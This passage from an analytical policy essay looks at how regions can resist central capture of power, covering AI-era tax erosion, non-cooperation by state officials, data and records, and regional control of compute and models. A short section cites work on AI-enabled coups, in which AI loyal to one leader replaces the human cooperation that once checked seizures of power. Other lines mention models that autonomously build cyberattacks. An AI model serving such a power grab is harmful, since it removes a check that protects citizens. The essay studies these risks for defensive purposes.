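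The fourth step is much stronger in the later stage that Korinek and Lockwood describe, in which AI systems run companies and reinvest nearly everything they earn. There would be little in wages or human consumption to tax, so governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital each year. In a simple version of the model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, around 4 percent. A region that tried this alone would give the owners a reason to build elsewhere.

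### A region's budget

Suppose a region spends 100, of which 80 comes from its own sources (50 from wage taxes and 30 from sales taxes) and 20 from transfers. Then its wage tax revenue halves. The table compares three responses, and its last column shows how much the region would lose if the center withheld a quarter of the region's transfers, roughly the punishment that Mexican towns received.

| | Wage taxes | Sales taxes | Transfers | Total | Own-source share | Loss if the center withholds a quarter |
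|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 80% | 5 |
| Transfers fill the gap | 25 | 30 | 45 | 100 | 55% | 11.25 |
| The region spends less | 25 | 30 | 20 | 75 | 73% | 5 |
| The region raises sales taxes | 25 | 55 | 20 | 100 | 80% | 5 |

The first response is the easiest, but it is also the only one that makes the region much more dependent. The others require closing a quarter of public services or collecting 83 percent more in sales tax. Mexico's poorer states faced a milder version of this choice after 1947 and accepted the money.

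The table holds sales taxes at 30, which is optimistic because people who lose their wages also buy less. If sales taxes fell to 20 and transfers filled that gap too, own-source revenue would be 45 percent of the budget. The central government might prevent the fall by sending cash to households. The sales tax would still legally belong to the region, but its revenue would depend on those payments.

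### What a region could tax instead

Land cannot move, and neither can data centers or power plants once they are built. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, took in about $900 million from them in fiscal 2025, largely through a tax on computer equipment. The county benefited from an early start and fast connections. Most places have to compete for data centers by giving up tax revenue. Virginia's legislative audit commission put the cost of the state's sales tax exemption for data centers at $928 million in fiscal 2023. Texas raised its estimate of the 2025 cost of its own exemption from $130 million to $1 billion.

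A region can do better when it can tax rents, which Korinek and Lockwood distinguish from normal returns. A rent is income above what the owner needs to make an investment worthwhile, so taxing it need not drive the investment away. A region with the only good site near a large power supply can tax the rent on that site. If ten regions have similar sites, the company can get them to undercut one another's taxes until they collect little of the rent. Servers also wear out or become obsolete within several years, and the owner can then put the replacements elsewhere.

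A region can also tax a share of profits earned across the country. Suppose a company makes 1,000 in profit, and a region has 4 percent of its sales, 1 percent of its payroll and none of its property. A formula based only on sales gives the region 40 to tax, while the older American formula, which averages the three shares, gives it about 17. Most American states with a corporate tax now use sales alone, which suits a region with many customers and no AI companies. Germany divides corporate tax among its states by payroll, which would give this region 10. A payroll formula will serve most regions badly if the remaining jobs gather at headquarters. No formula helps if the company books its profits abroad, and American states usually start from the federal definition of taxable profit. They can depart from it, as several did after Congress widened deductions for investment in 2025, but they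 then need their own auditors.

Transfers do less harm when the center has no discretion over them. The German constitution entitles the states to half of corporate tax and to the same share of income tax as the national government. Changing the division of value-added tax requires the consent of the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit. A German chancellor could not simply halve Thuringia's income tax share to punish it. In the example, a region with 45 in transfers of this kind would be about as secure as one with 45 in taxes of its own, as long as the center obeyed the constitution. Such rules are hard to write once the center and the regions are in dispute, so regions would do best to secure them while wage tax revenue is still strong. The rules also protect only the regions' share of a tax, so the regions still lose money if wage tax revenue falls.

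Regions could own part of the capital instead of taxing it. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that public funds buy shares in AI companies early, so that their returns grow with the technology. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a proposal by the legal scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz to collect a tax on AI companies in shares rather than cash, so the public would gain ownership without buying the shares. Alaska has invested oil money through a similar public fund since the 1970s. The fund holds more than 80 billion dollars, and the yearly withdrawal is now the largest source of the state's general revenue.

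Few regions have oil to start a fund with. To replace the 25 that the region in the example lost by withdrawing 4 percent a year, a fund would need 625, more than six times the region's annual budget. If the fund keeps its shares with a bank or depository that answers to the national government, the center could freeze them as easily as the Treasury emptied Budapest's account.

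## Central dependence on local officials, police and records

A national government can freeze a region's money fairly easily, but it has more trouble replacing the region's staff and records. Most laws take effect only when somebody checks a form, runs a jail or makes an arrest, and in many countries that person works for a province or a city. If the national government cannot enforce its will without these people and their records, a province or city can resist by withholding them. It can do this without blocking national officials, by leaving them to do the work themselves. The harder that work is for them, the more the refusal matters.

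### The personal liberty laws

American states used this kind of refusal against slavery. A federal law of 1793 let slaveholders seize people who had escaped to another state and take them before a federal judge or a local magistrate for permission to remove them. Federal judges were few, so slaveholders relied on local magistrates, constables and jails.

In 1837 Edward Prigg and several other men seized Margaret Morgan and her children in Pennsylvania and took them to Maryland without the certificate that Pennsylvania required. A Pennsylvania court convicted Prigg of kidnapping, but the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842). Justice Joseph Story reasoned that returning fugitives from slavery was a federal duty, so the states could not interfere with it. He also reasoned that the states did not have to help and could forbid their own magistrates to take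 part.

Massachusetts and Vermont passed personal liberty laws in 1843, and Pennsylvania and Rhode Island followed within five years. These laws barred state officials from helping slave catchers and closed state jails to them.

Congress responded in 1850 by creating its own enforcement system. Federal commissioners heard the cases and earned ten dollars for sending a person into slavery but five for releasing them. Marshals could order bystanders to help. The commissioners sent most of the people brought before them to the South, and thousands of Black northerners left for Canada.

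The new system was very expensive where the public was hostile. In 1854 the federal government used marines and artillery to move one man, Anthony Burns, from a Boston courthouse to a ship, at a cost usually estimated at $40,000 or more. He was the last person returned from Massachusetts under the law. The northern states' refusal made enforcement rare in some places but did not end it, and South Carolina listed the personal liberty laws among its reasons for seceding in 1860.

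### The anticommandeering rule

The modern version of Story's principle is the anticommandeering rule, under which the federal government may not order state officials to carry out federal programs. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that made states take ownership of radioactive waste if they failed to arrange for its disposal. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) extended the rule to federal laws that forbid states to act, which let New Jersey legalize sports betting.

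In *Printz v. United States* (1997), two sheriffs challenged a federal law that required them and other local sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers until a national system was ready. The Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four. Justice Antonin Scalia warned that federal power would grow immeasurably if Washington could use the police of all 50 states at no cost to itself.

The victory mattered less than it might have, because a federal computer system took over the checks from the sheriffs in November 1998. But the system still needed the states' records, and for years many states sent few of the mental health records that should have barred some buyers. Congress began offering states money to send more after a student killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in 2007.

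In *Printz*, the Court left open whether Congress may require states only to hand over information. A 1996 federal law bars states and cities from restricting the sharing of people's immigration status, and judges have disagreed about whether it is valid. The rule against commandeering also does not stop federal agents from doing the work themselves, or a sheriff from volunteering to help.

### Officials whom the president cannot dismiss

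*Federalism for the Worst Case* (Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman 2020) focuses on courts, police and election offices, and argues that control over staff matters more than court rulings. A president can transfer federal civil servants to powerless posts or loosen the rules that protect them. Turkey had a large and capable state, yet its government dismissed about 150,000 officials in the year after the failed coup of 2016. An American president cannot dismiss a state judge, a sheriff or a county election clerk, whereas Papen replaced Prussia's police chiefs within days of taking over its government in 1932.

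About 765,000 state and local police employees could make arrests in 2008, roughly six for every federal officer. Landau and colleagues compare 120,000 federal officers with more than 1.1 million state and local police, a ratio of about nine to one, but the census behind the larger figure includes civilian staff.

| | State and local | Federal |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who can make arrests, 2008 | 765,000 | 120,000 |
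| Officers who can make arrests, 2018 (state and local) and 2020 (federal) | 788,000 | 137,000 |
| Staff of prosecutors' offices, 2007 | 78,000 | 11,400 |

They claim only that this arrangement slows a takeover, since voters who support an autocrat can also elect judges and sheriffs who do. The anticommandeering rule may also hamper disaster response.

Prosecution can remove an official whom nobody in Washington can dismiss. In December 2025 a federal jury convicted Hannah Dugan, a Milwaukee judge, of obstructing immigration agents in her courthouse, and she resigned the next month.

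### Uncooperative federalism

States can also resist from inside federal programs. *Uncooperative Federalism* (Bulman-Pozen and Gerken, 2009) describes cases in which states carry out federal law in ways that challenge it. Sometimes a state takes the variation Congress allows further than Congress expected, as some did with welfare reform, or exploits a gap in the rules. In the strongest cases, states refuse to carry out the law, as states and cities did with parts of the Patriot Act, the counterterrorism law of 2001.

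They find three sources of this power. Washington depends on the states to run its programs, and depends on them more as state staff gain expertise. Regular contact teaches state officials how the federal agencies work and whom to persuade. State officials also answer to their own voters, which gives them a reason to object and some protection when they do.

Bulman-Pozen and Gerken think the Supreme Court should allow more commandeering, because officials inside a program can do more to change it than officials who stay out. The fugitive slave laws give their view some support, since the northern states' withdrawal led Congress to build a system those states could not influence. But officials' power to change a program from inside lasts only as long as Washington chooses to use the states to run it. An administration seeking lasting control would have good reason to take such programs back,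 and the anticommandeering rule would still let states refuse to help it.

### Immigration arrests without local help

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has sought to deport far more people than any recent administration. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency responsible, makes arrests most easily when a local jail hands over somebody it already holds. California, Illinois and several other states restrict such handovers and other help. In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed the Justice Department's suit against Illinois, Cook County and Chicago, holding that the Constitution lets them decline to help enforce federal immigration law.

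Elsewhere, many local agencies agreed to help ICE enforce immigration law. The number of these agreements rose from 135 in January 2025 to more than 1,000 that autumn, and Florida requires its county jails to sign one.

CNN analyzed federal arrest records from 2025 and found that about six in ten immigration arrests in Republican-leaning states were made in jails and prisons. In Democratic-leaning states, about seven in ten took place elsewhere, such as on streets and at workplaces. ICE also arrested more people in the Republican-leaning states. Local refusal to cooperate with ICE probably explains part of the difference, though Republican-leaning states may also jail more immigrants.

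In July 2025 Congress gave ICE about 75 billion dollars, and by January 2026 the government said it had hired 12,000 officers and agents, more than doubling the force. That month about 3,000 federal officers were operating around Minneapolis, roughly five times as many as in the city's police department. Officers shot and killed two US citizens, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, and large protests followed. A judge declined to halt the operation, but the administration announced its end in mid-February. Officials called it a success, though the protests and the deaths had made it much harder to continue.

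### Troops sent against governors' wishes

Governors normally command their state's National Guard, a force of mostly part-time soldiers, but the president can take control of it in some emergencies. Madison had counted on state-led militias to resist a federal army, but under this power state troops can become part of one.

In June 2025 President Trump took control of 4,000 members of California's National Guard during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles. Troops deployed on 8 June, the state sued the next day, and a federal district court ruled against the president on 12 June (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The judge found that the troops inflamed tensions and deprived California of people it needed to fight fires (JURIST, *US Ninth Circuit blocks removal of California National Guard from federal control*). A week later an appeals court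 suspended the judge's order, which left the troops under federal control (Roll Call, *Appeals court backs Trump control of National Guard in LA for now*, 2025).

Illinois was more successful. Trump announced a deployment of 300 Guard members to the Chicago area in early October, and a judge blocked it on 9 October. On 23 December the Supreme Court voted six to three to leave that order in place. The law lets the president call up the Guard when he cannot enforce federal law with "the regular forces". The government took this phrase to mean civilian officers, but the majority thought it probably meant the army. Under the majority's reading, as Howe explains in *Supreme Court rejects Trump's effort to deploy National Guard in Illinois*, the president would need legal authority to enforce the law with regular soldiers before he could call up the Guard.

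California finally won in the appeals court on 23 October 2026, when a split panel upheld a later injunction. The judges rejected the claim that there had been a rebellion in Los Angeles (Newsroom America, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal*, 2026). The ruling had little immediate effect because the deployment had ended months earlier, after the Illinois decision (Somin, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, 2026).

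Prussia's ministers also won part of their case, but only after they had been removed from office, whereas the American courts acted while the states still had their own governments and police. The rulings leave a president two ways to deploy troops in a state over its governor's objection. The Insurrection Act can allow the use of regular soldiers, and a friendly governor can lend troops, as the governor of Texas did for the Illinois deployment.

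### Voter rolls, benefit records and license plates

States have had mixed success in protecting their records, and it has depended largely on who held the copies.

From mid-2025 the justice department asked most states for their full voter rolls, including driver's license numbers and partial Social Security numbers. About a dozen states, mostly led by Republicans, agreed. By early 2026 the department had sued more than 20 others, and judges in California, Oregon and Michigan had dismissed the suits against those states. The department appealed. The anticommandeering rule is no defense against a criminal search warrant, which the FBI used in January 2026 to take about 700 boxes of ballots and other records of the 2020 election from Fulton County, Georgia.

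The agriculture department demanded the names, addresses and Social Security numbers of people who had applied for food aid since 2020. It first planned to bypass the states by getting the records from the companies that process the payments. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia sued, and in October 2025 a judge barred the department from cutting off money to the states that refused to hand over the records.

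The states were in a weaker position over Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, because they had already sent the records to the federal government as part of running the program. In June 2025 federal health officials gave the personal data of enrollees in several states to the homeland security department. Twenty states sued, and in August a judge temporarily blocked immigration officials from using those states' data. In December he allowed the government to share basic details such as addresses, but not medical records.

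Police license-plate records are often part of a private company's network. Thousands of local police forces use cameras from Flock Safety, which record passing cars and let forces search one another's data. Illinois forbids its police to share such data for immigration enforcement, but a state audit in August 2025 found that the federal border agency had been able to search it. Flock then paused its trial programs with federal agencies, and several cities ended their contracts. ICE can also buy plate records from commercial databases without any city's consent.

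### Whether AI can replace cooperating officials

The case that AI will weaken this kind of refusal runs as follows.

1. Enforcing a policy that many people oppose takes many workers, and most of them work for states and cities.
2. Linked databases, cameras and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves) reduce the number needed.
3. The center can buy or take the data without local consent.
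4. So local refusal delays the center less.

The claim about workers applies to mass programs such as deportation, but much less to measures against a few people, as in Hong Kong and Prussia. Local police who refuse to help can slow a roundup of millions, but they can't do much to protect an opposition leader whom federal agents already know how to find.

AI's effect on a mass program depends on which part of the work it replaces. Suppose federal officers spend 4 officer-hours collecting a person from a cooperating jail. If the jail refuses to hand the person over, they spend 30 officer-hours on the search and 10 on the arrest, which requires a larger team. A thousand officers, each working 1,600 hours a year, could then make 400,000 arrests with local help but only 40,000 without it. If AI cut the search to 3 officer-hours, they could make about 123,000 arrests without local help, still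 less than a third of the number possible with it. Even if the search took no time, they could make only 160,000, because each arrest would still take 10 officer-hours.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the physical work matters. Arrests, detention and guarding a hostile city still take people. ICE has more than doubled its staff while buying new software, including a $30 million system from the data company Palantir to help choose and track people for deportation. This is some evidence that data has so far made officers more productive without replacing them.

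The longer-term worry is that machines could do the physical work too. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, some of whom could refuse. AI that did the work of soldiers and officials could remove this check, particularly if its builders made it loyal to one leader. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator with a police force of drones and robots that always follow orders. Both works are mainly about national governments, but the cooperation of a state's police would no longer matter either. In the example, the 10 hours for each arrest would also shrink. No government has such a force yet, and building one would take years and require factories as well as capable software.

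Paperwork is closer to being automated. Landau and colleagues think the states have kept most everyday government partly because duplicating their institutions would be enormously expensive. AI that processes benefit claims or screens voter registrations would reduce that expense, and so reduce the dependence on state officials that Bulman-Pozen and Gerken describe. State officials would still answer to their own voters, but Washington would have less need to listen to those officials.

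A central authority may miss errors that local staff would catch if it does without them. In 2025 Texas ran its voter roll through a federal database and flagged 2,724 people as possible noncitizens. Officials in Travis County, which includes Austin, had better records and found that about a quarter of the people on their list had already proved their citizenship.

The third premise depends on whether the state has already shared its data. Judges protected the voter rolls of states that had refused to send them, but they protected only part of the Medicaid data that Washington already had. A court can order an agency to stop using a file much more easily than it can check that nobody has kept a copy or trained a model on it. A state is therefore safer if it collects less, deletes records sooner and writes limits into its contracts with companies like Flock. But a record that it never shares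 may not help a neighboring state find a stolen car.

AI also helps states that refuse to cooperate with the federal government. A state attorney general's office with a few lawyers could use it to search thousands of pages of federal filings and draft a response in the few days before an emergency hearing. Illinois set up a commission in October 2025 to collect evidence on federal agents' conduct in Chicago, and AI could sort the video and match it with official reports. It could also check license-plate search logs for officers who enter vague reasons to hide immigration cases. These uses make lawsuits faster and better documented, but they depend on the federal government obeying court orders.

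Visible force can provoke opposition that a state government could not organize by itself, as it did in Boston in 1854 and Minneapolis in 2026. AI could weaken this check too, if better data let a few officers quietly make arrests for which the central government would once have sent thousands. Data transfers are even less visible than quiet arrests. The states that sued over the transfer of Medicaid records learned of it from a news report, after the homeland security department already had the records.

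## Compute, data and AI models under regional control

A state attorney general can use AI to prepare a lawsuit against the national government only as long as someone keeps supplying the AI. Most public offices use models that run on the servers of companies that must obey national law. A regional government has independent capability if it can keep using AI when the national government or a company objects.

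### Four levels of independence

With an ordinary subscription, the AI company runs the model and can close the account, change the terms or retire the model. Users in Hong Kong had no say when OpenAI blocked their API access. The central government can also order the company to close an account, or pressure it into doing so.

A negotiated contract can add a notice period, limits on how the company uses the region's data, and a requirement to keep servers in the region. A company that withdraws in breach of the contract owes damages, but courts award them long after the service has stopped. Such contracts also usually excuse a company that is following a government order, so they protect a region much better from the company than from the central government.

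Once a region downloads an open-weight model, nobody can recall the file, though the developer could still sue over the license. According to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out computing power, the license for Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, permits internal use below certain thresholds. If the region runs the model on rented machines, their owner can end the lease. If the region owns the machines, the central government has to seize them, cut their power or ban the model to stop it. The US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

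A region that trains its own model doesn't depend on what developers choose to publish. But training takes far more chips, data and researchers, which makes the region more exposed to whoever controls the supply of chips. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Few regions could train even a model the size of the Swiss one alone. Adapting an existing open-weight model, as Hong Kong did with DeepSeek's, is much cheaper.

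### Who holds the machines and the models

Researchers often measure compute in H100 equivalents, which compare other chips with Nvidia's H100. The world total was about 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The research group Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The United States had about 75 percent in 2025 and China about 10 percent, according to an earlier Epoch AI estimate reported in The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP. Meet GDI*. China is unlikely to catch up soon by making its own chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

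Model development is at least as concentrated. In a chart based on Epoch AI's database, Poleg finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train leading models. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, yet they publish most of the strongest open-weight models.

Epoch AI cautions that a company based in one country may build its data centers in another, so the location of computing hardware doesn't show who owns it. Northern Virginia had 13 percent of the world's data center capacity of all kinds in 2024, according to the state's legislative audit commission, but hosting it gives Virginia's government no access to the computers. New York's public research computer, Empire AI, has 288 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each has the computing power of about 2.5 of the older H100s, Empire AI has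 roughly one twenty-thousandth of the world's AI computing power.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that foreign companies and governments will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute. No region owns enough to deter anyone, though the argument may hold for a continent. Regions can still rent compute, because the leading labs do not use most of the world's supply. Epoch AI warns that the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years, which would probably make machines scarcer and more expensive for everyone else.

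### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

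The dispute concerned federal purchasing and involved no order to cut off a state, but it shows that a national government can punish a supplier for setting conditions. A company that sells to both Washington and Sacramento has to consider this before siding with Sacramento. The majority's reasoning also applies to the states. If a supplier's influence over its model endangers the Pentagon, that influence also endangers a state agency whose supplier depends on federal goodwill.

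### What regions have built

New York has invested in computing hardware through Empire AI, a consortium of public and private universities. The consortium has more than 500 million dollars in public and private funding, including up to 340 million of state capital, according to the business journal CNYBJ. Its first system, Alpha, started in 2024 with 104 H100 chips. The second, Beta, cost 40 million dollars and came fully online in August 2026. Beta can run models 40 times as fast as Alpha and train them 11 times as fast, according to the University at Buffalo's news service UBNow (2026). A third system should start work in the first half of 2028.

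Empire AI serves researchers, and Columbia University tells its own researchers that the system is not certified to hold sensitive data such as patient records. New York's benefits office therefore could not lawfully move onto this powerful machine at short notice, even though the state controls it. *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026), from the governor's office, reports that the National Science Foundation used Empire AI as a model for a new federal program of regional AI hubs. The program could help states that have no such machine, though federal money can come with conditions.

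California has planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but has not built it. A law signed in September 2025 set up a consortium to design the cluster, with a report due by 1 January 2027. The work depends on the legislature funding it.

The southern German state of Baden-Württemberg built F13, an assistant that helps its officials summarize, draft and ask questions about documents. Two German companies helped develop it: Aleph Alpha built the prototype and STACKIT was the cloud partner (Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz, *Künstliche Intelligenz in der öffentlichen Verwaltung*, 2025). The state government told its parliament that development cost 755,000 euros in 2024 and 1.2 million in 2025, and that the whole state administration, teachers and police now use F13 (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Verwendung von Haushaltsmitteln aus dem Einzelplan 0201 Staatsministerium, Titelgruppe 87 „InnoLab_bw*,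 2026). The code has been open since July 2025, and other public bodies now share the development work.

Other German governments have made different choices. In December 2025 the research center ÖFIT compared their systems in its *Vorstudie* (2025). Hamburg's and Munich's assistants relied on OpenAI models through Microsoft's cloud. Hesse ran everything on six of its own graphics chips, using a model from 2023. North Rhine-Westphalia sent sensitive work to its own machines and the rest to outside clouds. The federal government plans to open its own AI platform to the states and towns, which would make it a supplier too. In May 2026 several states signed a letter of intent, published by North Rhine-Westphalia's digital ministry (MHKBD, 2026), to divide AI development among themselves.

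Schleswig-Holstein, in the far north, is moving 60,000 computers from Microsoft and other large suppliers to open-source programs. Its digital minister, Dirk Schrödter, said the reason is that the state must be independent (Niemeyer 2026, *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig*). By late 2025, almost 80 percent of workplaces outside the tax administration used the free office suite LibreOffice. The ministry expected to save 15 million euros a year in license fees, against a one-time investment of 9 million in 2026. An opposition legislator objected that far fewer than 80 percent of employees could work properly with the new programs, as heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft* reports.

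By September 2026, over 200 people in the state chancellery had moved from Windows to Linux, according to heise online (2026). This is a small start on 60,000 computers. ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026) reports a study in which 49 percent of state employees rated the change positively. The move does not involve AI, but a government gains little from owning an AI model if it needs a supplier's permission to open its own files.

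### What a strong model would cost

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in December 2026, takes up 1.56 terabytes. It fits on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, though vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says its equally large predecessor could "barely fit". Spheron, which rents out such servers, reports in *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) that one of them produced 2,073 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second while answering 64 requests at once.

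Baden-Württemberg's administration has 51,500 workplaces with computers. Suppose a third of the staff, about 17,000 people, use the assistant on a working day, and each gets ten answers of 1,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning. That makes 170 million tokens in eight hours, or 5,900 a second. Three servers could handle the average load, but peak demand might be twice as high and require six. With two spares, the state would need eight servers, or 64 chips.

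In November 2026, Spheron's price was $53.92 an hour per server, on terms that let the provider take the machine back without notice. The table adds 50% to that price for guaranteed machines. For owned servers, it assumes a price of $600,000 each and four years of use. It also assumes 15 staff at $130,000 each.

| Yearly cost, millions of dollars | Rented | Owned |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 5.7 | 1.2 |
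| Network, storage and repairs | included | 0.6 |
| Electricity and cooling | included | 0.3 |
| Staff | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Total | 7.7 | 4.1 |

The state government put the cost of the usual commercial product at 26 euros a month per workplace, or about 16 million euros a year for all 51,500. That comparison makes the state's own system look cheaper than it should, because licenses for only 17,000 people would cost about 5.3 million. Running its own system therefore seems to cost the state about as much as a subscription, if it can hire the engineers.

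AI agents that work through whole case files could easily write 20 times as many tokens. The state would then need about 114 servers at busy times, which would cost about 81 million dollars a year to rent and draw about two megawatts. Baden-Württemberg could afford this because it spends more than 60 billion euros a year, but a poor province or a mid-sized city probably could not.

### How much the lag matters

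In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached it. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. This difference matters to governments that distrust Chinese models. Texas and New York both barred the Chinese app DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025. Using a different index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

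The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts it at six to seven months in October 2026. The British government's AI Security Institute had earlier found a lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

A lag of three months is unimportant for most government work, since a model that could process tax returns in September can still process them in December. An administration's actual lag depends more on how often it updates its model. Hesse's, for example, was two years old when ÖFIT looked at it.

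In conflicts between attackers and defenders, the side that finds a flaw first can use it. If the center's model discovers a flaw in a region's tax system in June and the region gets an equally good model in December, the flaw may stay open for six months. Companies also decide who gets the newest tools. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on its own, to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Anthropic's researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar skills, about five months later. Until then, a region's security staff could use such a model only if Anthropic let them.

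The measured lag between open and closed models probably understates a region's disadvantage in a serious conflict. Raschka compares open models with closed ones that anyone can buy, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A national government might get access to those unreleased models, and it could also run many more copies. If a region has 64 chips and the center has 64,000, the center can run a thousand times as many agents to search for flaws, even with the same model.

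A region can reduce this disadvantage with ordinary security measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. An office that installs updates within a day and keeps its payroll off the internet is safer than one with a better model and outdated software.

### Permits, water and power

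A region that owns no chips may still have some control over chips that others own, because a data center needs land, planning permission, a connection to the grid and often a lot of water for cooling. In the United States, cities and counties usually decide on planning permission, and states regulate the utilities.

Many local governments have begun to refuse data centers. In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, banned new ones for a year, and Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large project whose developers wanted city water. Madison and New Orleans adopted one-year pauses in January 2026. In April, Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause on large data centers, but the governor vetoed it. These measures came from worries about electricity bills, water and noise, and had little to do with checking federal power.

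State and local governments have the most control over a data center before it is built, but even then a developer can often get around them. The Tucson project went ahead outside the city with a design that does not use the city's water for cooling. Once a data center is running, shutting it down would also disrupt the banks and hospitals whose systems run there, and a court would probably step in. Texas has kept some control over running sites through a 2025 law that requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to have equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency. The law does not give the state the right to disconnect them in a political dispute.

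National governments have tried to get around local refusals. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for data centers and to offer federal land for them, where local zoning generally does not apply. The energy department chose four of its own sites. That October the energy secretary asked the federal energy regulator to set the rules for connecting users above 20 megawatts to the transmission grid, a matter mostly left to the states. In Britain, ministers approved a data center at Abbots Langley, north of London, in 2025 after the local council refused it.

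A permit may be more useful for obtaining compute, as well as tax revenue, than as a threat. Suppose a region approves a 100-megawatt data center on condition that the owner sets aside one percent of its power for public use. That is enough power for about 55 servers of the kind described above, nearly seven times what Baden-Württemberg would need for its assistant. The region would have to own those servers and hold the passwords, because otherwise its access would depend on another contract.

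### Control of data

Officials who use a company's model send it whatever they are working on. Baden-Württemberg's government says it cannot pass sensitive administrative data to commercial clouds, which rules out commercial AI in most of its offices. Keeping data inside the country does not fully protect it, because a 2018 American law can oblige American companies to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. In June 2025 a lawyer for Microsoft France told a French senate committee under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without France's consent.

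Encryption protects data less well in AI use than in storage. A region can encrypt its stored files and keep the only key, but a model normally has to process unencrypted text, so the company running the model can usually read it. Some newer chips can shield data while processing it, but the region then has to trust the chip maker.

The questions officials ask an AI model may reveal more than their files. State lawyers who use a hosted model to plan a case against the national government leave a record of their strategy on an outside company's server, and investigators could demand it from the company without telling the state. Munich's assistant stores past conversations only in each user's browser, which limits what a search of the city's servers would find, but the text still goes to Microsoft's cloud for processing. A region that runs a model on its own machines can decide how long to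 keep such records, and the national government has to get them from the region itself.

### Depending on a company or on the center

In ordinary times, the national government is often a safer supplier than a private company. It has no reason to raise prices, it rarely goes bankrupt, and courts can make it treat regions equally, while a company may drop an unprofitable product even if many clinics use it. In a conflict over central capture, the company becomes the safer supplier, because the national government is now the region's opponent and the region cannot switch to another national government.

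Companies usually have no stake in such a conflict, and a region can play one off against another. They tend to give way to whoever has power over them, as Google did over the Catalan polling-station app and the camera company Flock did after the Illinois audit. A large state that buys a lot can therefore win concessions that a small one cannot. The center may find it harder to pressure a foreign supplier, but that supplier answers to its own government. In a presentation for Schleswig-Holstein, Schrödter argues that swapping a foreign closed product for a European one only replaces one dependence with another.

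A second supplier helps only if the two can fail separately. If each has a 5 percent chance of cutting off a region in a given year, and the reasons are unrelated, the chance of losing both is one in 400. If both would obey the same government order, the chance of losing both to such an order is the same as the chance of losing one.

ÖFIT judges that Germany's federal administration runs little risk of being blackmailed over its large AI systems. The systems mostly run on the administration's own hardware, and the administration can replace the models fairly easily and needs no outside company to operate or develop the systems. F13 has open code and replaceable models, but it began with a company as its cloud partner.

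A region needs that much independence for only some of its work. It could use commercial models for everyday tasks and keep an open-weight model ready on its own machines for payroll, benefits and legal advice. On the assumptions above, two owned servers and four staff would cost about a million dollars a year and serve some 6,000 people a day. The staff would have to use the reserve system regularly, because an untested backup might fail during a cutoff.

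## American state AI laws and federal preemption

A state that owns very few chips can still regulate the companies that build and sell AI. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, according to MultiState (2025), a government relations firm, though only a small fraction would have placed broad duties on AI developers. President Trump wants one national rule, but Congress has not written it, so he has tried to restrain the states with his existing powers.

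### Ceilings, floors and executive orders

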